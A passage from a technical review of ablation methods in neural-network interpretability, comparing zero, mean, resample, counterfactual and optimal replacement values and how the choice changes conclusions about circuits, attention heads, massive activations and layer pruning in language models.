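A remaining objection to zero and mean ablation is that they remove variation the model may depend on. Suppose a model is trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses a third module, M3, instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is 0, zero and mean ablation both replace its output with 0, just as dropout does, so M3 takes over and M2 appears to do nothing. A resampled value is usually not 0, so M3 stays inactive, the wrong value from M2 affects the answer, and the test shows that M2 matters.

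In a numerical version, M2 outputs 1 or −1 equally often, depending on the input. M3 outputs 0 unless M2's output is 0, in which case M3 outputs the value M2 should have had. The answer is M2 + M3, ignoring M1. Setting M2 to 0 leaves every answer unchanged. Resampling M2 gives the answer the wrong sign half the time, for an average squared error of 2.

The example was presented as somewhat unrealistic, and it depends on a backup that responds only to an output of exactly 0. A backup that responded whenever the right answer was missing from the residual stream could also respond to a resampled value. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation and still found self-repair, in which later components offset the loss of an ablated one.

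The objection that ablation takes the network off-distribution also applies to resampling, though less strongly. The component does produce the resampled value on some inputs, but the other components are still responding to the original input, and the combination may never occur in a normal run. Li and Janson note that a neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that the network would not produce. Checking whether an intervention is off-distribution is therefore not enough to tell a bad replacement value from a good one.

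### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation by its source. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input that the model needs. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which can make the model process the input as though it were a different one. The false information can also contradict what other components carry, which may produce later activations unlike any that occurred in training.

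A classifier with only two possible inputs illustrates the difference between removing a component's information and replacing it with false information. The classifier depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and it gives the two labels probabilities of (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give (0.5, 0.5). The loss, which here measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. This loss comes from the false information and not from off-distribution activations, since every activation after the component is the same as it would be on the other input.

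The same division explains the increases in loss in the worked example. Removing the information raises the loss by 1. Resampling raises it by 2 because half of the draws also insert the wrong value. Zero ablation raises it by 26, and on Li and Janson's account the extra 25 is spoofing. "Spoofing" is an awkward word for this, since removing a constant that the network always relies on does not imitate another input. But it does put the later component in a state that it never reaches in a normal run, which their definition covers.

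To isolate deletion, they define a *total ablation* as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the current input and so carries no information about it. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation does not, because the matched input depends on the original and shares most of its words. Adding random noise to an activation is also only a partial ablation, since some of the original value remains.

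All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the deletion cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson therefore look for the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, and they prove that optimal ablation gives it.

The proof takes a few lines. For any constant a, let

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

be the average loss when the experimenter always puts in a. Now take any total ablation, and let A be its replacement value, which may be random. Because A is independent of the input, learning that A = a doesn't change which inputs are likely, so the average loss in those cases is g(a). The average loss over all cases is therefore E[g(A)], an average of values of g. By definition a* gives the lowest value of g, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it. Hence

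g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)].

In the worked example, g(a) = 1 + (a − 5)². Resampling gives the average of g(4) and g(6), which is 2, while the optimum is g(5) = 1.

This argument requires independence, so it does not cover counterfactual ablation. If a component has the same activation on an input and its match, counterfactual ablation changes nothing and the loss increases by 0, which can be less than the increase under optimal ablation. Li and Janson suggest that the matched input may leak information that helps with the task.

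The theorem proves that optimal ablation does the least damage, but not that this minimum is the right measure of a component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no fully precise definition of importance and that some spoofing may remain. If a component normally carries exact information, there may be no constant that represents "unknown", and even the best one would give the rest of the model false information on some inputs.

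### Placing the values on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how strong a signal each replacement value inserts. They worked mainly with true and false statements in four language models. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted, and they looked at single neurons whose activations distinguished the two. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements, and d its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. They then express a replacement value v as a dose:

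λ = 2(m − v)/d.

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the neutral midpoint, and −1 is the partner's activation. In the component that outputs 4 or 6, m is 5, and on an input with an activation of 4, d is 2. Zero ablation then has a dose of 5, so it amplifies the component's signal fivefold instead of silencing it. On inputs with an activation of 6, d is −2 and the dose is −5, so zero ablation reverses the signal and amplifies it fivefold.

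Zero is neutral on this scale only if the midpoint is zero. Ahmad and colleagues report that neurons specialised for a task rarely rest at zero. The mean is neutral on average if the reference set contains both classes equally often. In the version of the example with 80% fours, the mean of 4.4 has a dose of 0.6 on inputs with an activation of 4 and −0.6 on the others, so it still favours the common class. Even with a balanced set, the mean can have an extreme dose for a pair whose two activations are close together, because d is small. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1.

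Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is equally likely to draw from either class. A draw from the same class as the original input has a dose near 1 and changes little, while a draw from the opposite class has a dose near −1 and swaps the signal. If the draws come from general text, where a specialised neuron may have an average activation near zero, resampling is roughly zero ablation with added noise. The choice of inputs can therefore matter as much as the choice of ablation method.

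This scale works only when there are two classes that differ along a single direction. With more classes, the same replacement value can have a different dose for each later component, depending on which differences between classes that component responds to.

### Choosing a value to fit the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation researchers use to test it. This suggests that researchers should choose the replacement value to fit their question, and it also makes zero ablation more defensible than its critics allow.

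Zero ablation suits the question of what it would take to produce a behaviour from scratch. If a researcher tests a circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, those components still contribute their average outputs, whereas zero ablation removes them. For this question, the component that always outputs 5 is part of the answer, so the damage of 25 from zeroing it is a correct result rather than an artefact. However, the damage should not count as evidence that the component carries information about the input.

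*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero on similar grounds. It measures how a model's benchmark performance changes when a group of heads contributes nothing, and it treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. The choice was also practical, because the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses zeros for its main experiments, but it grants that they are arbitrary and repeats the experiments with means as a check. This is probably the easiest way to find out whether a conclusion depends on the constants that zeroing removes.

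Zero is hardest to justify as a replacement value when a component's output is normally far from zero. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) note in *Circuit Breaking* that zero can then be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to later components. Training with dropout would address this by teaching the network to treat zero as a sign that a component has stopped working. But Li and Janson point out that it would also encourage the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes them harder to study separately. Training a new network with dropout also doesn't help explain an existing one.

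Resampling avoids unusual values but pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. If a head copies names in the indirect object task, resampling it from another prompt may make the model write "Susan" when the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John", so it would largely miss this. Averaging over many draws makes the measurement less dependent on any one name, but each run still inserts a wrong name. In the worked example, the results average 0 under both resampling and mean ablation, but the average loss is 2 under resampling and 1 under mean ablation.

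Using a mean requires choosing a reference set to average over, and the obvious choice, the task's own prompts, can be wrong. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. In the task's own prompts, one name always occurs twice, so a mean over them would have preserved this information, which the model needs to find the answer. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

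Li and Janson had a smaller version of the problem. Their prompts varied in length, and only the longest reached the last position, so the mean there would have been the activation from a single prompt. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Counterfactual ablation gives the most control over what is deleted, but someone has to design the matched inputs, which always takes judgment. For text, these inputs usually have to match the originals word for word except in a few places. This is manageable when the differences are names or years. For a broad behaviour, it may be difficult or impossible to say what a neutral version of the input would look like.

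Optimal ablation needs no matched inputs, but the constant it finds may be off-distribution. In the classifier with two inputs, the best constant produces even odds, and the component never outputs such a value on either input. Li and Janson restrict the constant for an attention head to directions in which the head can write, but this doesn't guarantee that the head ever writes that vector. The best constant for a component also depends on what else is ablated, so a search through many candidate circuits cannot simply reuse the same constants, and refitting them for every candidate would take too much computation.

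More seriously, the fitting procedure can lower the loss by choosing a constant that activates a backup. In the numerical version of the three-module example, the best constant for M2 is 0, because M3 then takes over and the loss falls to 0. Optimal ablation would therefore make M2 look unimportant, as zero and mean ablation do, even though M2 produces the answer in every normal run. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for a task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small, one of the models on which Li and Janson tested their method.

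## The same component under different replacement values

Li and Janson also measured how much the replacement value matters in practice. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn on indirect object prompts, then repeated this for each kind of replacement value with the same prompts and measure of damage. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' next-word probabilities, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

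| Replacement value | Average damage | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
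| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant Li and Janson could find, resampling did five to six times as much, and replacing with the mean did three times as much. All of these methods delete the same information, so losing that information can explain at most 11% of the damage from zeroing a typical component. The rest is spoofing.

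For the median component, counterfactual and optimal ablation did nearly the same damage, but averaged over all 156 components, counterfactual ablation did more than eight times as much damage as optimal ablation. More than four fifths of the total damage from counterfactual ablation must therefore have come from the half of the components where the two methods disagreed most. That half probably includes the components with the largest measured effects, which are the ones researchers tend to write about.

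Zeroing orders the components differently from counterfactual ablation, so it does more than multiply every component's damage by nine. The rank correlation between the two methods is 0.590, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones. With only five components, swapping the first and third would give a similar correlation of 0.6. A claim that some head is among the ten most important for a task can therefore hold under one replacement value and fail under another. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation, but its ordering agreed with that of counterfactual ablation about equally well, so a method can exaggerate the damage without making the order worse.

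Optimal ablation came closest to the counterfactual ranking, at 0.907. Li and Janson compared the other methods with counterfactual ablation because its matched inputs share most of their words with the originals, which should limit spoofing. But two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, neither optimal nor counterfactual ablation would reveal the importance of a component whose backup takes over completely.

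The two means gave almost the same results, so Wang and colleagues' precaution of averaging over three-name prompts made hardly any difference for single components. It may matter more in their own test, which replaced most of the model's heads at once, because the constant replacement values together could have supplied part of the answer.

### Constants that a network relies on

Li and Janson's zero ablation was also milder than it could have been. They left activations unchanged at the padding token in front of every prompt, because attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal. These activations are the same for every prompt, so they carry no information about the input, but the network may still depend on them.

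*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that removing near-constant values can severely damage a model. It studies a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and vary little relative to their average. In two language models, the experimenters set these numbers to zero where they first appear, and in a separate test set them to their averages. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

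| Intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on PG-19 | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| First model, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Second model, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Second model, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, since three of them offer two choices and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing a handful of numbers therefore left both models with no measurable ability on the tests. Both models still worked when the same numbers were fixed at their averages. As with the toy component that always outputs 5, the models depend on the constant but not on the small variations around it.

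The finding may not apply to every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the original conclusions came mainly from two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and treats the claim that removing massive activations is always harmful as a hypothesis that needs wider testing. Its experiments also cover models with other designs, including GPT-2, Falcon, OPT and Phi-2. The paper computes the means on one collection of text and applies them to three others, with separate means for tokens at the start of a text and tokens elsewhere. This is a stricter test of whether the values are constant, because the means are applied to text that wasn't used to calculate them.

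### A result that changed direction

In one informal report from 2026, changing the replacement value reversed the conclusion about one attention head. The report covers a spare-time project on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector down into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a recently used word or phrase. Zeroing one head in the layer cut this feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head listed. The researcher had half drafted a write-up presenting this head as the feature's source before trying mean ablation, which raised the feature's activation by 7%.

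This comparison overstates the case that the 57% was an artefact of zeroing and that the head doesn't drive the feature. The percentages appear to describe the feature's average activation over a set of test sequences, and the researcher took the head's mean over the same sequences. Mean ablation preserves a component's average contribution, so if the feature depended linearly on the head, its average activation could not change, however much information the head supplied.

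Suppose a feature equals the output of the component that outputs 4 or 6, so the feature's average is 5. Zeroing the component lowers that average by 100%. Mean ablation leaves it at 5, even though the feature no longer carries any information about the input. A better measure would compare the feature's activation on each sequence before and after the ablation, or test whether the feature still distinguishes repeated phrases from other text.

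Real features usually stay at zero until some threshold, which makes them nonlinear, so mean ablation can change their averages. In the same project, ablating a different head lowered a second feature by about 30% under both methods. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the 57% figure, because removing a constant cannot explain it.

### Cases where the choice made little difference

Zero ablation and mean ablation should have similar effects when a component's average activation is already close to zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested this on a large scale in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, although their aim was to find a better replacement constant. They studied the neurons inside each attention head, which are the individual numbers the head later turns into its output to the residual stream. Most of these neurons had values distributed roughly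 symmetrically around zero, but a minority had distributions that were centred elsewhere or had two peaks.

*Peak ablation* replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value, found by sorting the activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. The idea is that a neuron stays at a default activation unless the input contains something relevant to it. Restoring the default would then remove the neuron's information without adding noise.

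They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and repeated this for three random selections. They tested two models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa Large), and one that classifies images (ViT Base). The table gives the loss with half of the attention neurons ablated.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling method |
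|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
| ViT Base | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Of the three constants, the peak did the least damage in all three text models and zero did the most, but the differences were small compared with the total damage. In the image model, the differences were not statistically significant, and the choice of neurons mattered far more than the choice of constant. The order also changed when more neurons were ablated. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peaks.

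The peak can also be a poor choice in principle. If the component outputs 4 and 6 equally often, the peak has to be one of the two, so the replacement is right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Its average squared error is 2, the same as for resampling and twice that of the mean. The peak does better in the version of the earlier example with 80% fours, where it is 4, the constant with the lowest average absolute error.

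Resampling did much more damage than any constant, but Pochinkov and colleagues used an unusually harsh form of it. They took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, text that OPT had generated or, for the image model, random pixels. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how resampling from ordinary inputs compares with using the mean.

Zero and the mean are also nearly equal mainly for ordinary neurons. Ahmad and colleagues found that neurons specialised for a task rarely have a baseline activation of zero, but random selection picks few of them. The choice of constant may therefore make little noticeable difference when neurons are removed at random to shrink a model, but it could greatly change the result when a researcher studies one hand-picked neuron.

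The choice of replacement value also made little difference in a small transformer that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The model had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. The researchers ablated every head at many points during training, using zero, mean and resample ablation, and plotted how the resulting increase in loss changed over time. The curves had mostly the same shape under all three methods. The main exception was a second-layer head whose importance peaked temporarily under zero ablation but not under the other two methods.

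Resampling separated the types of head most clearly, but the researchers considered the practical differences small enough to use mean ablation by default. But similar curves are a weaker form of agreement than similar rankings. If zeroing always did nine times as much damage as another replacement for one head, and three times as much for a second, each head's curve would keep its shape, but the two heads could swap places in the ranking.

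### Locating a fact

The replacement value can also change where in a network a behaviour seems to take place. Li and Janson showed this with GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They modified an existing method called causal tracing, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"). The noise tends to lower the probability of the correct answer. The experimenter then restores the outputs of a few layers to their normal values and records how much of the lost probability comes back. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise, and kept the rest of the method.

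The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3%, and the fitted constant reduced it further, to 8.7%, partly because noise leaves some of the original information in place. The two replacements differed more in how much of the lost probability was recovered by restoring attention layers at the last word of the prompt. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%. With noise, the best group of five layers recovered 20.2%, and the groups in the middle of the network recovered an average of 7.0%.

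The results with noise therefore suggest that many attention layers contribute a little, while those with the constant suggest that a few late layers contribute most. With the constant, restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone brought back more than 8% of the lost probability. Li and Janson consider this a more precise localisation. It does single out fewer layers, but we can't tell whether it is more accurate, because nobody knows independently which layers of GPT-2 XL recall the fact.

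### One circuit under several tests

The replacement value matters more when experimenters ablate most of the network at once, as they do to test whether a circuit is sufficient. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for identifying indirect objects by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with their means over three-name prompts. They also replaced the outputs of the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. The remaining circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

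Their first change was to ablate connections instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, but leaving a head intact keeps its connections to every other head in the circuit, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating every connection outside the circuit raised the score substantially. When they took the circuit's token positions into account, the median score across prompts was well above 100%.

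A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablation must have removed influences that normally reduce that preference. Such a score is no better than one below 100%. Miller and colleagues find the result above 100% concerning because the test that produced it matches the original hypothesis more closely than any other they ran.

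Resampling from three-name prompts instead of using their mean lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every token position, ignoring the circuit's distinctions between positions, also lowered it. They conclude that some of these variations would have made the original researchers much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

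Even the number of prompts behind the mean mattered. Wang and colleagues used about seven three-name prompts for each sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they added more. The component that outputs 4 or 6 suggests why. The average of n random draws still varies around 5, with a variance of 1/n, so replacing the output with such an average costs

1 + 1/n.

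Averaging over one draw is the same as resample ablation and gives a loss of 2. With seven draws the loss is about 1.14, and as the number of draws grows it approaches 1, the loss under true mean ablation. A mean over a few prompts is therefore a mixture of resample and mean ablation.

The score also depends on how experimenters average the results. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the intact model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 0.5. The first method gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500%, which gives 287.5%. A prompt on which the intact model barely prefers the right name can dominate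 the second score.

This may explain some of the spread between prompts, where a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few small denominators are unlikely to explain. Prompts that begin with the repeated name, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", scored consistently higher than those that begin with the other name. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. An average near 100% can hide this if scores above 100% offset scores below it. Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

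### Circuits found with different replacement values

These tests all started with a finished circuit, but the replacement value also affects which circuit a search finds and how large it has to be. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small, which they describe as having 32,491 connections, for the best circuits under four kinds of ablation. On the indirect object task, with 1,000 connections left intact, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

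Li and Janson also compared these circuits with ones earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the handmade one and a loss 84–85% lower on the indirect-object task. On the task of completing a year, the loss was 70–84% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the handmade ones had a loss only 29% and 42% lower, respectively. They take this as support for optimal ablation, reasoning that researchers who had studied the mechanism in detail probably found the important parts.

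This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the handmade circuits are nearly right. The search fits the constants and selects the connections together, so the losses may also be low because the constants make up for some of what the circuit lacks. The constants can supply anything that is useful on every prompt, but not information about a particular prompt.

Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, for example, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to extract small working models from GPT-2 small. They ablated one component at a time, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed it if the ablation increased the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. With zero ablation they could delete the component entirely, but with mean ablation they left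 its average in the network as a constant.

At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation did. This is partly because zeroing adds damage of its own, so more components exceed the threshold. But raising the threshold didn't remove the disadvantage. On a task of predicting the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", zero ablation could shrink the model by up to about 20%, not counting the embedding and unembedding matrices, before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation produced a model that was 33% smaller and still got every test prompt right. It contained all 12 MLP blocks but only two of the 144 attention heads. A version 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLP blocks, was right on 83.6% of prompts.

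The extracted models also lacked many of the heads that researchers had identified by hand. On indirect objects, García-Carrasco and colleagues' model kept only about 57% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit but answered every test prompt correctly. They suggest that some of the missing heads contribute very little, and that a mean can replace a head that looks important under resampling. But they computed the means on prompts for the task itself, so the constants include whatever the removed heads output on every such prompt. The two heads that complete the acronyms are therefore helped by the average outputs of the other 142, which are still in the model.

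## Removing parts one at a time and in groups

Experimenters have long surveyed whole networks by removing each component in turn, then removing growing numbers of them together and plotting the drop in performance. In the best-known early survey, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers that, like transformers, keep a running sum to which each block adds its output. Deleting a block is therefore zero ablation. They trained a network of 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and deleted each block in turn. Deleting one of the few blocks that also shrink the image had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. In VGG, an older design without a running sum, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

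Each VGG layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it never received in training. In the residual network, the block after a deleted one still receives the combined outputs of the remaining earlier blocks. The difference in how the two networks respond to deletion therefore does not show that VGG's layers contribute more.

Veit and colleagues explained the robustness by counting routes. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, which gives 2^54 routes through the network, and deleting a block removes half of them. After ten deletions 2^44 remain, about a thousandth (the paper mistakenly says a millionth), yet the error was only around 0.2. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random, as it would if they removed models from an ensemble that votes. The comparison is helpful but loose. The routes are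 not separate models, because they share the same blocks and each block responds nonlinearly to the whole sum it receives. The number of routes is also a poor measure of the damage, since the first deletion removes half of them with hardly any effect.

### Units that respond to one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They scored each unit by

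selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing a unit, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none.

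They used zero ablation because replacing activations with their means did significantly more damage on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. This is probably because these networks turn every negative value into 0, so a unit often outputs 0 but may seldom output its mean.

Later work disputed what the correlations mean. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit mainly hurts particular classes, and hurts them more than removing a randomly chosen direction does. The difference in overall accuracy was small, partly because in a task with 1,000 equally common classes, losing 50 points of accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Accuracy on other classes can also rise and cancel the loss, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes. *Selectivity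 considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit removal could explain the conflicting results, since another unit may carry the same information. It cites an experiment in which removing units one at a time gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing them cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

### Why small losses do not add up

Experiments on attention heads give the clearest evidence that removing parts one at a time is misleading. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in an English-to-French translation transformer and in BERT, a transformer language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

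Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those eight improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. These individual effects don't add up to the effect of removing many heads together. When 80% of the heads in this part of the model were removed, the score fell by about six points, to around 30. Summing the individual effects predicts a gain of 2.56 points from removing all 96 heads. The largest loss it predicts for any set of heads is about 2.6 points, from removing the 22 heads that each lowered the score when removed alone.

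A layer can lose a larger share of its attention heads when the other layers keep theirs. BERT could lose all but the best of the twelve heads in any one layer without a statistically significant drop in accuracy. When heads were removed throughout the model, accuracy showed no noticeable drop until about 40% were gone, then fell sharply. A translation model's performance began to fall sharply at about 20%.

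When several components can do the same job, performance drops only when the last of them is removed. The measured effect of removing one component is correct, but it applies only when the rest of the network is intact.

Some components have few substitutes. In the last layer that carries information from the English sentence into the French translation, keeping only the best head lowered the translation model's score by 13.56 points. Removing more than 60% of the heads of this type severely degraded its translations. An average over all heads would have hidden how much the model depends on this type.

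### Whole layers of language models

Engineers want to delete whole layers from large language models because this makes the models faster on any hardware. They often choose the layers using Block Influence, a score that measures how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, and remove the layers with the lowest scores. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method that introduced this score kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20–30% of its layers. Such results encouraged the belief that many layers are unnecessary.

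Newer experiments show how much the effect of removing layers depends on the test. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several open models. The share of problems solved on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, fell from 79.3% to 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B without eight layers, and from 89.4% to 2.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B without seven.

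They then trained the damaged models on answers that the intact models had written. The table gives some results for Llama after this training, with Block Influence used to choose the layers and a general set of instructions used as the prompts.

| Test | Task | Score after removal and training | Share of the intact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose an answer to a knowledge question | 66.8% | 98.4% |
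| OpenBookQA | Choose an answer to a science question | 26.0% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K | Work out a maths problem | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval+ | Complete a computer program | 34.8% | 63.4% |
| MBPP+ | Write a program from a description | 18.5% | 39.0% |

The damaged model kept an average of 90.3% of its intact score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on four tests in which it had to write the answer, including one on summarising. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. On OpenBookQA, which offers four choices, the damaged model did barely better than guessing, yet this counts as keeping 77% of the original score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing before computing each share lowers the multiple-choice average to roughly 76%. The 90.3% figure therefore overstates how much of the ability survived, although the multiple-choice average is still higher than the average for written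 answers, and the MMLU result remains strong after this correction.

Because of the retraining, these scores reflect what the remaining layers can learn to do, but they are not an upper limit on recovery. Training every weight on GSM8K's training problems brought Llama back to only 51.5%, less than training on general instructions did.

Removing layers is especially damaging to long reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, fell to nearly zero once 10% of the layers were gone. The paper's introduction also describes a collapse after a single removal, but this is too strong, because in one of the paper's experiments the model still solved about 48% of the problems with one layer missing,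 averaged over three pruning methods. Once two layers were gone, more thinking no longer helped much.

Removing a layer could make a model fail at long answers without removing any particular ability, because a small loss of accuracy on each token adds up over the answer. Suppose a model makes an error that ruins the answer on one token in 10,000, and removing a layer raises this to one in 1,000. The chance of finishing a 10-token answer without such an error falls from 99.9% to 99%, but for a 5,000-token answer it falls from 61% to less than 1%.

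Shrestha and colleagues tested whether something more specific was lost. They asked models questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", so that errors could not accumulate. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy even on these questions. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy on this task averaged 29% across the models. In one longer solution, a damaged model set up a problem about eggs correctly but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in computer code.

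Garbled text does not fully explain the lower scores. In Qwen and Llama, removing layers around the point of greatest harm to maths and coding left the writing largely fluent. In Mistral-7B, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid answer but did not lower its score. Together, these results resemble a double dissociation between fluent writing and correct answers, although the two halves come from different models.

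Removing single layers hardly affected summarising, except where it made the model's text degenerate in general. A survey that tested only summaries and multiple-choice questions would therefore have classed some of the layers needed for arithmetic as dispensable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports a related split, in which early layers matter most for retrieval and for the probabilities assigned to given text, while middle and late layers matter for reasoning and for writing answers. It also finds that this pattern varies strongly with the metric and the model, so the split should not be taken to show where abilities are located in general.

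### Greedy removal

If the effect of removing a component depends on what else is missing, a ranking made in the intact network becomes outdated after the first removal. Suppose A and B each supply the same essential signal, and C makes a small contribution. In the intact network, removing either A or B alone doesn't change performance, while removing C lowers it by 0.1. Someone who follows this ranking removes A and B first and loses the essential signal. Greedy removal avoids this mistake by measuring the effects again after each removal. Once A is gone, B is essential, so C is removed next.

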